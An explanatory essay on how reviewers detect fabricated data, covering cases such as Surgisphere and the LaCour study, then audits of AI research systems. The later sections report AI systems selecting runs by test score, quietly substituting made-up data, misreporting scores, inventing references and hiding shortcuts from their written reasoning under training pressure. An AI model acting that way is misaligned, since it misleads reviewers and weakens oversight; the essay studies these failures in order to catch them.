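Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, analysed 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He found false data in 67 (44%) of the 153 trials for which he had individual patient records, compared with six (2%) of the 373 trials for which he did not.

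His definition of false data covered material copied from published papers, duplicated rows or columns, impossible values and incorrect calculations. Some of these can be honest mistakes. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought it would have been retracted had its false data been found after publication. He classed 26% of the trials with patient records as zombies, and 1% of the others.

Most of his methods were simple. He coloured the cells of each spreadsheet by value so that repeats stood out, and plotted each column in the order the authors had supplied it to look for recurring sequences. When he found one, he ran simulations to estimate how often it would occur by chance. He also examined the digits after the decimal point separately. He recalculated the averages and statistical tests and compared them with the manuscript. Someone inventing data has many more chances to make a mistake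 in a spreadsheet than in a paper, because the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells, while a typical trial paper reports averages for about five patient characteristics.

Carlisle had earlier devised a test that needs only the published paper. Randomised groups should differ in age or weight about as much as chance would produce, so groups that are far too similar or too different suggest a problem. He applied the test to more than 5,000 published trials, and more than 80 had extreme results, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Data in dozens of clinical trials may have been 'deliberately falsified'*. But at the 1% threshold, the test missed 61 (84%) of the 73 submissions to *Anaesthesia* with false data.

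Other checks did little better. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) re-examined 209 trials from the last year of Carlisle's study, 35 of which had problems serious enough to warrant retraction. Of those 35, 33 had been preregistered, about the same share as for the other trials. A standard checklist for bias rated 34% of the 35 as high risk, compared with 44% of the trials with milder problems. All 35 had patient records available, partly because nobody can find invented records in a trial that supplies none, so other zombie trials may have gone unnoticed.

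### How Carlisle chose the trials

The 44% comes from a selected group of trials, so it does not estimate how many trials overall contain false data. Until March 2019, Carlisle asked for patient records only when something looked wrong, such as copied text, incredible results or an author with a history of false data. He made 16 such requests. The journal then began asking routinely, but mainly for trials from the seven countries that submitted the most: Egypt, China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

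A fairer comparison uses all submissions before and after the change. Carlisle found false data in 12 of 314 trials (4%) before it and 61 of 212 (29%) after. Authors are unlikely to have become so much less honest within a year, so most of the increase probably came from checking patient records. The 29% may be too low, because 75 of the 212 trials still came without those records.

Carlisle's suspicions didn't predict false data very well. He found it in half of the 16 trials he had picked out as suspicious and in about 43% of the 137 whose records he examined later, mostly after routine requests.

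All these figures depend on Carlisle's judgement. Ioannidis (2020), in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, an editorial published with the study, points out that Carlisle gave no measure of whether a second person would have classified the trials the same way. Carlisle asks whether his expectations about China and Egypt influenced what he found. Ioannidis nevertheless applied the rates from the seven countries to all their registered trials and estimated that almost 90,000 were false. That estimate is unreliable because it uses only seven trials from Egypt and four from Iran, all sent to one specialist journal.

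Ioannidis also thinks that Carlisle undercounted, because he could catch only clumsy fabrication. Carlisle did miss some at first. He did not notice repeated sequences in one trial until its fourth revision, when the authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. In another trial, with 536 patients, he found the copied blocks only after sorting the rows by age, height and weight, and by then the journal had published it. So a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in a spreadsheet has ruled out only the cruder kinds of fabrication.

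### Surgisphere's hospital records

On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were giving to Covid-19 patients. It linked the drug to a higher risk of death, based on what its authors described as the records of about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals. The records came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors.

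The enormous sample and a lead author from Harvard made the paper persuasive, and within days the World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug. Reviewers had the manuscript and its summary tables. Carlisle notes that only one author had access to the patient data, so the others had seen little more than the reviewers.

More than 100 outside researchers soon asked in an open letter where the data came from. *Guardian Australia* reported that the study counted 73 deaths in a handful of Australian hospitals by 21 April, when the whole country had recorded only 67. Surgisphere replied that it had put an Asian hospital in the Australian group by mistake.

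Desai's co-authors arranged an independent audit, but Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, citing confidentiality and its client agreements. Because the auditors could not check the records, the three co-authors retracted the paper on 4 June. A second Surgisphere paper, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, was retracted within the hour. Carlisle finds it illogical that the authors said they could "no longer vouch" for the data, since they had never been able to.

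### A canvassing study in *Science*

In December 2014, *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour, a doctoral student at UCLA, and Donald Green, a professor at Columbia. The study reported that a conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser made voters much warmer towards gay people, and that the change lasted more than a year.

The paper gained credibility from Green's name and from a dataset that anyone could download. But Green had analysed only the files LaCour posted online. He later called his failure to check the original survey responses "a serious mistake", according to Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025).

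Some expert readers noticed that the results were odd. *Fake Science, Real Consequences* (Healy, 2015) quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman, who was amazed by a shift of 0.8 on a five-point scale but then thought of a plausible reason why opinions on this subject might move so far. A contributor to Good Authority's *Fake study on changing attitudes* says theory normally works this way, with researchers stretching their ideas to explain the unexpected. HuffPost reported that other social scientists noticed when the study came out that the results varied less than they should have.

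David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students, exposed LaCour and Green's study by trying to reuse its method. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) gives a day-by-day account. The two admired the study and launched a pilot for a follow-up in May 2015. LaCour and Green had reported that 12% of people agreed to take part, but the pilot's rate was far lower. Hoping to learn how the original team had achieved its rate, they contacted the survey firm they believed had run the study and asked for the employee they thought had helped. The firm did not know the project, had never employed anyone by that name and could not have done much of the work described.

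They went back to the data the same day. In one question, voters rated their feelings towards gay people from 0 to 100. People tend to give round numbers, especially 50, and the first round of answers had this pattern. The later rounds lacked it, and each looked like the first round with random noise added. The noise followed a perfect bell curve.

The first round also matched a national survey from 2012 so closely that a statistical test found no difference between them, although LaCour's voters supposedly all lived in Los Angeles County. With nearly 12,000 voters, the sample was large enough to show a difference, and the same test found a clear one between LaCour's voters and the national survey's Californian respondents. The simplest explanation was that someone had taken the first round from the national survey and generated the rest.

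Green asked *Science* to retract the paper on 19 May, four days after the survey firm's reply. He told Broockman's team that LaCour had confessed to falsely describing at least some of the data collection.

A year later, Broockman and Kalla published their own study, which found that ten-minute doorstep conversations could substantially reduce prejudice against transgender people. The idea behind the retracted paper may therefore have been partly right, which is a good reason not to treat a plausible conclusion as evidence that the data are real.

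### A preprint on AI and new materials

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint describing an experiment on 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American company. Those with access to an AI tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two eminent MIT economists, praised Toner-Rodgers's AI study in the press. In *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, an investigation for the *Wall Street Journal*, Dugan and Lahart add that the findings were believably messy, since the AI tool mostly helped the scientists who were already the best and many of its users disliked it. Toner-Rodgers presented the study at MIT and at a national seminar, and a leading economics journal was considering it.

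Charles Elkan, a computer scientist who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon, raised the challenge. He doubted that such a good tool had existed at the time of the supposed experiment. He could think of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. In January 2025 he emailed Acemoglu and Autor, who began investigating and took the case to MIT.

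MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) said the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. But 3M and Corning told the *Journal* that they had not run the experiment or given him data.

A materials scientist could have found other problems in the text. One notes in a blog post, *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, that the preprint used a single scale of atomic similarity to compare new materials as different as metal alloys and polymers, which makes little sense. The resulting chart looked much like one in a drug paper that Toner-Rodgers had cited. Almost every result was also clear and statistically significant, which is rare in a study of something so complicated.

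Earlier drafts also contained clues. Dugan and Lahart found that the number of research teams fell from 421 in the April 2024 draft to 221 in the September draft, a drop that anyone who had kept both drafts could have questioned.

### Check whether a reported mean is possible

Reviewers who can't get the raw data can still check the published numbers with a small test called GRIM ("granularity-related inconsistency of means"), which Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced in 2016. It works for whole-number data, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 5, because the total must also be a whole number.

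Suppose a paper reports that 23 children rated a reading app from 1 to 5 and that their mean rating was 3.47:

1. Multiply the mean by the number of children: 3.47 × 23 = 79.81.
2. Take the whole numbers on either side, 79 and 80, as the possible totals.
3. Divide each by 23. The results are 3.43 and 3.48 after rounding.

No set of 23 whole-number ratings can have a mean of 3.47, so something in the paper is wrong. The error may be innocent. If four children skipped the question, for example, the mean could be 66 ÷ 19, which rounds to 3.47. The reviewer should ask how many children answered before suspecting anything worse.

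With 23 people, only 23 of every 100 two-decimal means are possible, so someone who made up the decimals at random would fail the test about 77% of the time. Brown and Heathers tried it on 71 suitable psychology articles, and about half had at least one impossible mean. They obtained the data for nine of those articles and found a reporting error in every one.

The test stops working once a sample reaches 100 people, because every mean with two decimals is then possible. It would not have caught the headline figures in any of the three cases above, which all involved more than 1,000 people. It also doesn't work for measurements such as weight, which don't have to be whole numbers, and it can't catch someone who invents a whole spreadsheet and calculates the means correctly.

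Other checks on published numbers have similar limits. Carlisle condemned one trial without seeing its records because it reported 32 rates and the number of patients in each was even. If odd and even numbers are equally likely, the chance of that is about one in four billion. One table in Toner-Rodgers's preprint marked an estimate of 0.195 with a standard error of 0.105 as significant at the 1% level. Their ratio is 1.86, and that level requires about 2.58. But a reviewer who pointed this out might only have received a corrected table.

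### Which questions to ask

Short, factual questions exposed these three studies. Could an auditor see the records? Who at the survey firm had worked on the project? Which company was it? Honest researchers can usually answer such questions quickly, at least in confidence. A request for more detail about fieldwork is less revealing, because the dog park hoaxers could have satisfied it by making up more.

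- **Ask for the earliest version of the data.** Green had the tidied files but not the original survey responses. Ioannidis warns that a shared dataset may have gone through dozens of rounds of cleaning, so a dated export from the survey or hospital system is better. (For research by an AI system, reviewers can ask for its code and work log too.)
- **Confirm the source independently.** Dugan and Lahart report that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the web address corningresearch.com, which could have made emails look as if they came from Corning. An editor should find the contact details of a company or survey firm without the author's help.
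- **Ask someone who has used the method.** Reviewers rarely have time to run a pilot, but a colleague who runs similar surveys could say whether it is realistic to interview nearly 90% of people again.
- **Find a reader from the field the data describe.** Economists were well placed to judge Toner-Rodgers's statistics, but not his measurements of crystals.

### Costs and privacy

Most authors hand over their data if a journal asks before deciding on their paper. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) reports that *Anaesthesia* emailed authors to request data from 68 trials between June 2023 and February 2024. The journal received patient records for 59 trials (87%), although most of the manuscripts had not mentioned sharing data. For six trials, authors found errors in their own papers after the request, before anyone else had checked the data.

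Checking the data takes longer than asking for it. Carlisle told Ioannidis that he spent an average of three hours on each trial with a spreadsheet, and more than 24 on one of the zombies. Reviewers typically report spending about four to six hours on a paper, so three more hours would lengthen a review by 50% to 75%. For a journal, checking 137 spreadsheets in roughly a year would take about 410 hours, or one day a week. Carlisle suggests that journals employ a part-time analyst.

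Finding false data may not prevent its publication. Other journals later published many of the trials in which Carlisle had found false data, and *Anaesthesia* had great difficulty getting universities to investigate. Critics also take a personal risk. Broockman told Retraction Watch that people's first instinct is often to criticise whoever raises the problem. Kalla advises younger researchers to be direct but respectful and curious, since the evidence is seldom as clear as it was in LaCour's case. Both think that fraud does less damage to research than more common faults such as carelessness and selective reporting. Requests for data can reveal some of those faults too.

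Authors can fairly object that patients did not agree to let strangers read their records. In Bramley's study, the authors removed identifying details before sending the data, and only one team refused on ethical grounds. Removing names may not conceal the identity of a patient with a rare disease in a small town, so some data should go only to an editor or analyst who has promised confidentiality. The *BMJ* requires authors to put data and code in a public repository, but a journal can check data without publishing them.

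Anonymising data can also destroy evidence. Carlisle found some copied blocks by sorting patients by exact age, height and weight, which would have been harder if the authors had rounded those figures. He also needed the original row order to see some repeated sequences. If exact records can't leave a hospital, an independent analyst could examine them there. Companies can make the same arrangement to protect commercial secrets. Surgisphere's co-authors sought roughly this, but the company refused. *The Lancet* has since required more than one author to have accessed and verified the data.

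## Ask an AI author for its code and work logs

A researcher who tries 40 analyses and reports the best one may keep no record of the other 39. When an AI system does its research on a computer, software can easily save every command and result. Reviewers of AI-written papers can therefore ask for a work log that few human authors could supply. How useful the log is depends on its accuracy and on where these systems go wrong.

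### From idea to finished paper

The Tokyo company Sakana AI and several university researchers developed The AI Scientist, a system that does machine-learning research. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe its four steps:

1. A language model proposes research ideas in a field the user chooses, each with a plan for experiments. It searches a database of papers and drops ideas that are too similar to existing work.
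2. The system writes code and tries many versions of it, moving from a basic working version through tuning to the main experiments. It then runs ablations, which are tests that remove part of a method to see how much that part matters. The best version from each stage becomes the starting point for the next.
3. The system writes the paper section by section, using the notes and charts it made during the experiments, and looks up references.
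4. An AI reviewer scores the paper.

A hidden claim can enter at any of these steps without anyone intending it. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that code can run without errors and still implement the wrong algorithm. A search that keeps the best version may keep one that scored well by chance. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, point out that a paper can look consistent because it repeats the same misread result in every section.

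*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon et al., 2026) describes a Google system that puts its research through simulated peer review and rebuttal. A simulated reviewer's objections may expose real mistakes, but a system that revises a paper to satisfy a reviewer can also make it more persuasive without making it more accurate, which would result in a misaligned claim.

### AI-written papers that passed peer review

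Sakana's team submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at the ICLR 2025 conference, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) places it in the top 45% of submissions. The paper was about a technique meant to help a language model generalise. The team withdrew it, as they had planned to whatever the outcome.

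The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Sakana's own researchers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

Nobody edited the papers, but people chose the most promising outputs at each stage and checked that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. Yamada and colleagues argue that without this filtering, the system would have produced the same three papers along with many others. That is true, but the workshop's reviewers never saw the others, so the result doesn't show how an unfiltered paper would have done.

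People were more involved in two other cases. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) note in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that an ICLR 2025 workshop accepted work from a system called Carl, and that ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper from another, Zochi, into its main programme. Human experts must approve both systems' work after the idea stage, after the experiments and after the writing.

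ScientistTwo is more recent and apparently much stronger. According to Nam and colleagues, it beat the best published human result on 86 of 107 research problems, and two AI reviewers rated its papers above the average for accepted papers at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. The system uses simulated review while preparing its papers, so it may have an advantage with AI reviewers that it would not have with human reviewers.

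### What two systems did with an invented task

Luo and colleagues studied what AI research systems do before the paper appears. They tested The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, which can work with or without human feedback. They invented a new task because a language model may already have seen the answers to a published one. The systems had to develop a program that could learn a hidden rule from examples. Each example was a string of coloured shapes, and the rule determined whether the string was acceptable. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place.

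They looked for four failures: choosing easy datasets, using test data in training, reporting only flattering measures, and selecting runs by their test scores.

Luo and colleagues tested how each system chose datasets by offering it 20 of varying difficulty, under random names and in a random order, with the best known score on each, and asking for four. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82% of those it took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets, but only when it could see the scores. The easiest of five difficulty levels made up 47% of its choices with the scores shown and 18% with them removed. Neither system looked for datasets on which its own method did well.

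Machine-learning researchers set aside a test set, which their program should not use until the end. To detect systems that used it early, Luo and colleagues reversed a random 20% or 30% of its labels, so that even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. They ran each system 20 times and found no early use of the test set.

But some scores were still too high. The AI Scientist v2 scored between 97% and 100% in four runs where it took a smaller sample or made up new data instead of using the full dataset, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper. The log for one of those runs included a reason, which was to speed up training or prototyping. A reviewer with that log could have caught the undisclosed substitution.

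To test whether the systems favoured flattering measures, Luo and colleagues gave them two equally valid ways to score their programs and altered the data so that one looked worse. Neither system consistently picked the one that looked better. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-based measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, and usually reported both when the colour-based measure came first. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used something else, such as a measure it had devised itself. These choices were arbitrary rather than self-serving, but a reader who saw only one measure would not know why the system had chosen it.

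The systems failed most clearly at selecting runs. Researchers normally choose between versions of a program using separate validation data, and use the test set only once, on the winner. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five finished candidates, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed only the test scores, so the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score.

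The AI Scientist v2 never picked that candidate before the change, but picked it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory picked it 1% of the time before and 10% after. Test scores therefore influenced which run each system would report, much as a drug company might report the best of ten outcomes. Real candidates seldom have such contradictory scores, so the effect on an ordinary paper is probably smaller.

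Even so, picking a winner this way inflates its score. Suppose five versions are equally good, and chance makes their test scores vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest of the five scores will be about 1.2 points too high on average, and the highest of 20 about 1.9. If a paper reports only the winner, that luck looks like an improvement.

These systems ran on older models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But both systems selected runs by test score because their selection step had access to the test results. A more honest model might not fix that unless the developers also hid those results.

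### What the logs and code added

Luo and colleagues next tested whether an AI auditor, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find the four failures. For each failure, they gave it rules on what to look for and 200 projects, half of which had the failure. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

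| Failure | Detection rate, paper alone | False alarm rate, paper alone | Detection rate, with logs and code | False alarm rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Using test data in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Reporting flattering measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting runs by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

The last row is about selective reporting. If a reader initially thinks that 20% of AI-written papers have this problem, the chance that a flagged paper has it is 0.2d ÷ (0.2d + 0.8f), where d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate.

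Among 1,000 papers, 200 would report selectively and 800 would not. From the papers alone, the auditor would flag 64 of the 200 and 200 of the 800, so a flag should raise the reader's estimate that a paper reports selectively only from 20% to 24%. With logs and code, the auditor would flag 134 of the 200 and 216 of the 800, so a flag should raise the estimate to 38%. That is a good reason to look more closely, but the paper still probably doesn't have this problem.

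If an auditor with only the paper flags nothing, the reader's estimate should fall from 20% to 18%. If the auditor also had the logs and code, the estimate should fall to 10%.

These rates may not apply to ordinary submissions. Some failures were rare or absent in the systems' own projects, so Luo and colleagues planted them by hand and changed the logs to match. The auditor also knew which failure to look for each time, and no human reviewers took part. Because the auditor received the logs and code together, the results do not show how much each contributed.

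### One inflated score

Meng and colleagues at Google audited 75 papers from five AI research systems, including their own. For one paper, The AI Scientist v2 had to decide how to spread language models across a set of computer chips, with a higher score being better. The paper reported a score of 25.39, but the code submitted with it scored only 22.79 when Meng and colleagues ran it.

They traced the 25.39 to a different run in the system's records, an ablation that removed part of the method. The model writing the paper had received summaries from all the stages and used a score from the wrong one. The best published human result was 21.89, so the true improvement was about 4%, not the 16% implied by the paper's figure. If the run's label was accurate, the method also worked better without one of its parts.

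A reviewer with only the paper would see nothing wrong with 25.39. With the code and work logs, the reviewer could search for that number and see which version of the code produced it.

The same kind of mix-up explained why scores did not reproduce in four of this system's seven papers with that problem. One of them reported a score that was 4.7% too low, which is hard to explain as self-promotion, so at least some of these errors probably came from confusion between runs.

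### Invented references and borrowed methods

Google's audit also looked for references to papers that do not exist. Software searched several databases for each reference, a language model compared near matches, and people checked everything it flagged.

| System | Invented references | Scores that reproduced | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
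| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 196 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 42 of 201 | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 21 of 222 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 0 of 337 | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

ScientistOne is Google's own system, designed to keep the kind of evidence that the audit checks, so its good results are unsurprising. Meng and colleagues also had to adapt The AI Scientist v2 heavily to their tasks, which probably lowered its score for matching the code.

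DeepScientist and AI-Researcher wrote references from the model's memory, while The AI Scientist v2 and ScientistOne took theirs from a database. The three invented references from AutoResearchClaw were all the same real paper, listed under the wrong title in a file that people had prepared. An AI reviewer accepted three of the 30 papers by DeepScientist and AI-Researcher, though the accepted papers may have had fewer invented references than the rest.

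A reviewer should check the references, which takes little time and requires no logs. But real references are weak evidence that the rest of a paper is accurate. The AI Scientist v2 invented no references, yet more than half of its scores failed to reproduce. Even ScientistOne described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model in one paper, but the code was a fixed routing method that used no language model.

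AI systems can also reuse other people's methods without credit. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research was plagiarised and to look for the sources. The experts examined 50 documents, most of them research proposals, along with ten papers by an earlier version of The AI Scientist. They found that 12 (24%) copied or borrowed heavily from earlier work, and the original authors confirmed each case. The share was 36% when Gupta and Pruthi included cases where they could not reach those authors.

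One proposal for measuring how uncertain a language model is followed a published paper step by step but renamed the parts, calling a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Experts in an earlier study had rated the proposal's novelty and feasibility without looking for a source, and they didn't notice the copying.

The experts assumed plagiarism, which may have made them too quick to find it. In four cases, the original authors lowered the experts' similarity rating by at least two points on a five-point scale. Gupta and Pruthi counted only the corrected ratings. But they had no human-written proposals for comparison, so the study does not show that AI systems copy more than people do.

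Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, identified none of the sources. In a separate test with deliberately plagiarised proposals, two language models recognised about 89% when they received the original paper alongside the copy, but only 51% and 69% when they had to search for the original themselves. A work log might narrow that search, because it can list the papers the system retrieved before it proposed a method. Nobody seems to have tested this, and checking the log would miss anything the model reproduced from memory.

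### Whether the log can be trusted

In a work log, software usually records commands, files and results as they occur, and the AI system writes its own notes and reasoning. The written reasoning is easier to follow, but it may omit what influenced a decision, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned.

Training can make a model less likely to mention the shortcuts it takes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut, whether or not it took one.

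Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects the real increase, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46.

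This was a small run and not part of any released model. But in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

Reviewers should therefore take an admission in the reasoning seriously, but they shouldn't be reassured by the lack of one. The reasoning is worth searching because, even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts there. To find the other shortcuts, reviewers need the commands and results. If the code loaded 500 examples instead of 10,000, the command log will show it, whatever the model wrote.

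Those records can also be false or incomplete. Luo and colleagues altered logs by hand for their own test, and an author could do the same to remove a failed run. An AI system with permission to edit its log could too. A log is more trustworthy if separate software saves it where neither the AI system nor the author can change it.

Some selection happens outside the log. If someone runs a system 30 times and submits the best paper, that paper's log can be complete and accurate without including the other 29 runs. Sakana's team disclosed how they chose their three papers, but a reviewer may have to ask other teams how they chose theirs.

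### What to request and how to read it

A reviewer could ask for:

- the number of papers and runs the system produced, and how anyone chose between them;
- the original log of commands and results for every run, not a summary that the AI system wrote afterwards;
- the code, with the exact command that produces each table and figure and the result to expect;
- the data that the code actually loaded, including any samples or made-up examples.

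For a reviewer with little time, the best place to start is the number in the abstract. The reviewer can find it in the log, check that the submitted version of the code produced it, and count how many other versions the system tried.

AI tools can do some of this work. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes one that reads and runs an AI-written paper's code to check whether the code supports the claims. The system in *ARIS* (2026) gives a paper and its raw results to an AI reviewer with no memory of the project, preferably built on a different company's model or at least a different model family. The reviewer looks for problems such as reporting only the best of several runs.

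People still need to read what these tools flag. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) examined 20 of the flags its auditor raised on scientific code that had passed its tests. Some pointed to real differences between the code and its description. Others came from contradictory instructions or from tests too weak to tell right answers from wrong ones.

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a trial of a full audit process at the STAI-X 2026 conference. Authors explained how to reproduce each result and what might prevent it, then an AI system checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers. After people reviewed the system's findings, the organisers raised 20 issues with authors, covering ten papers. All 20 were closed, mostly through corrected code, extra material or clarification, though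 some results remained only partly verified.

Failed runs were a poor guide to which papers had problems. Of 85 unsuccessful checks, 68 gave no reason to contact the authors, often because the experiment was too long to repeat or the data were private. Three of the 48 successful checks did require asking the authors a question. Code can run without errors and still prove little, for example if it only prints numbers the authors saved earlier.

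The authors' explanations can help an AI checker interpret such results, but they can also sway it. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier test in which rewriting the explanations on a checklist led an AI checker to assess the papers more favorably, although the papers had not changed. An AI author could probably learn to do this too, so a reviewer should run the important code before reading its explanation.

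Reviewers also need to check their own reproduction before accusing anyone. Dong and colleagues describe a project at the ICML 2026 conference whose organisers had to withdraw a claim that a paper's result was wrong. The organisers had compared running times in different units.

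## Use an AI reviewer and know what it misses

Most submissions arrive without work logs, so an AI reviewer usually has only the paper. Researchers have tested AI reviewers by planting errors in papers, much as medical journals tested human reviewers. Detection rates range from about 1% to 81%. To interpret a rate, a reader has to know which model reviewed the papers, its instructions, what kind of errors the researchers planted and how they scored the reviews.

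### From one prompt to a staged review

The simplest AI reviewer is a language model given a paper and a one-sentence request for a referee report. This setup doesn't require the model to compare the abstract with the tables, redo a calculation or open a cited paper.

The system that Biswas and colleagues built for the AAAI-26 conference divides the work. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-5. Software first converts each PDF into text with marked-up equations and tables, because the model misread both when it had only the PDF. The model then works through five stages, each with its own prompt:

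1. Story: the research problem, the gap the authors see in earlier work, their main contribution, and whether the evidence supports the main story.
2. Presentation: whether the paper is clear, well organised and easy to follow.
3. Evaluations: the datasets, measures, statistics and rival methods. The model can run code here.
4. Correctness: the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables, again with code.
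5. Significance: how the work compares with published research, which the model finds through web search.

Each stage also receives the results of the earlier ones. The system then drafts a review, checks the draft against the paper for unsupported criticisms and factual mistakes, and revises it. In a sample of 100 finished reviews with 1,356 references, Biswas and colleagues found only one faulty reference, a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

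Other designs try to make the model check more of the paper. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems, including OpenAIReview, which reads one passage at a time and keeps a running summary. The summary helps it notice when a symbol no longer matches a definition given several sections earlier. Skepthical, from *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), downloads the cited papers, checks equations with algebra software and checks numbers by running code.

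### Early tests with broken reasoning

In August 2025, Dycke and Gurevych tested whether breaking the link between a paper's results and its claims changes an AI reviewer's report. They started with 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing and had a language model write 391 flawed versions. Some versions presented a correlation as a cause or dropped a condition from the main finding. Others added a result that no experiment had produced, or shrank a result until it no longer supported the conclusion. For comparison, they made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as switching from American to British spelling.

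Dycke and Gurevych compared the reviews by the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive remarks and the overall score. The AI reviewers ran on models such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. For every reviewer, the flawed versions did not affect any of these measures significantly more than the harmless versions did. When they simulated a reviewer that mentioned each flaw and lowered its score, all three measures changed significantly, so the test could detect a reviewer that responded consistently.

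The test could not identify an AI reviewer that detected problems only occasionally, because a few correct detections could easily get lost in the variation between reviews. Even when the edits were harmless, reviews of the original and edited paper shared only 27% to 57% of their points, depending on the system.

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 of the flawed papers and counted a flaw as found only if the review listed it as a weakness. Its own system found 27% of the flaws. The best of the other systems found 21%, although its model was about 50 times larger. ProReviewer keeps a log of the claims in the paper under review, marks each as supported, weak, invalid or still to verify, and uses the log to decide what to read next.

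Two systems that had learned from past conference reviews found only 2% and 5% of the errors. Zubeldia and colleagues tested OpenReviewer, a small model trained on about 79,000 such reviews, and it found less than 2% of the errors they had planted. A model can apparently learn to imitate reviews without learning to check papers.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B. He planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions, leaving evidence against each one in the paper. The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the abstract's numbers against the tables and the text against the figures.

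The two models did best when a single sentence was enough to reveal the error. Pixtral caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a claim that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)". But with the ordinary request, neither model found any of the reversed trends, where the text might say accuracy fell when the table showed it rising. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures the model never received.

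### Flaws in the story

Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI-26 system with a benchmark called SPECS. A language model inserted 783 flaws, one at a time, into 120 papers accepted at the previous year's conference. The table compares the full system with a single prompt.

| Kind of flaw | Detection rate, one prompt | Detection rate, full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
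| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

Of these, story flaws are the closest to claims hidden by a paper's framing. Biswas and colleagues do not define story flaws separately, but their appendix lists what the story stage has to analyse. Judging by that list, a story flaw is either a fault in how a paper presents its problem, the gap in earlier work or its main contribution, or a main story that the evidence does not support. The overstated title of the reading-app study would be one example.

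Nearly all of the improvement in finding story flaws came from asking about them. The story stage also found 67% of these flaws before any other stage had run. A reviewer without the rest of the system might therefore get much of the benefit from one focused prompt.

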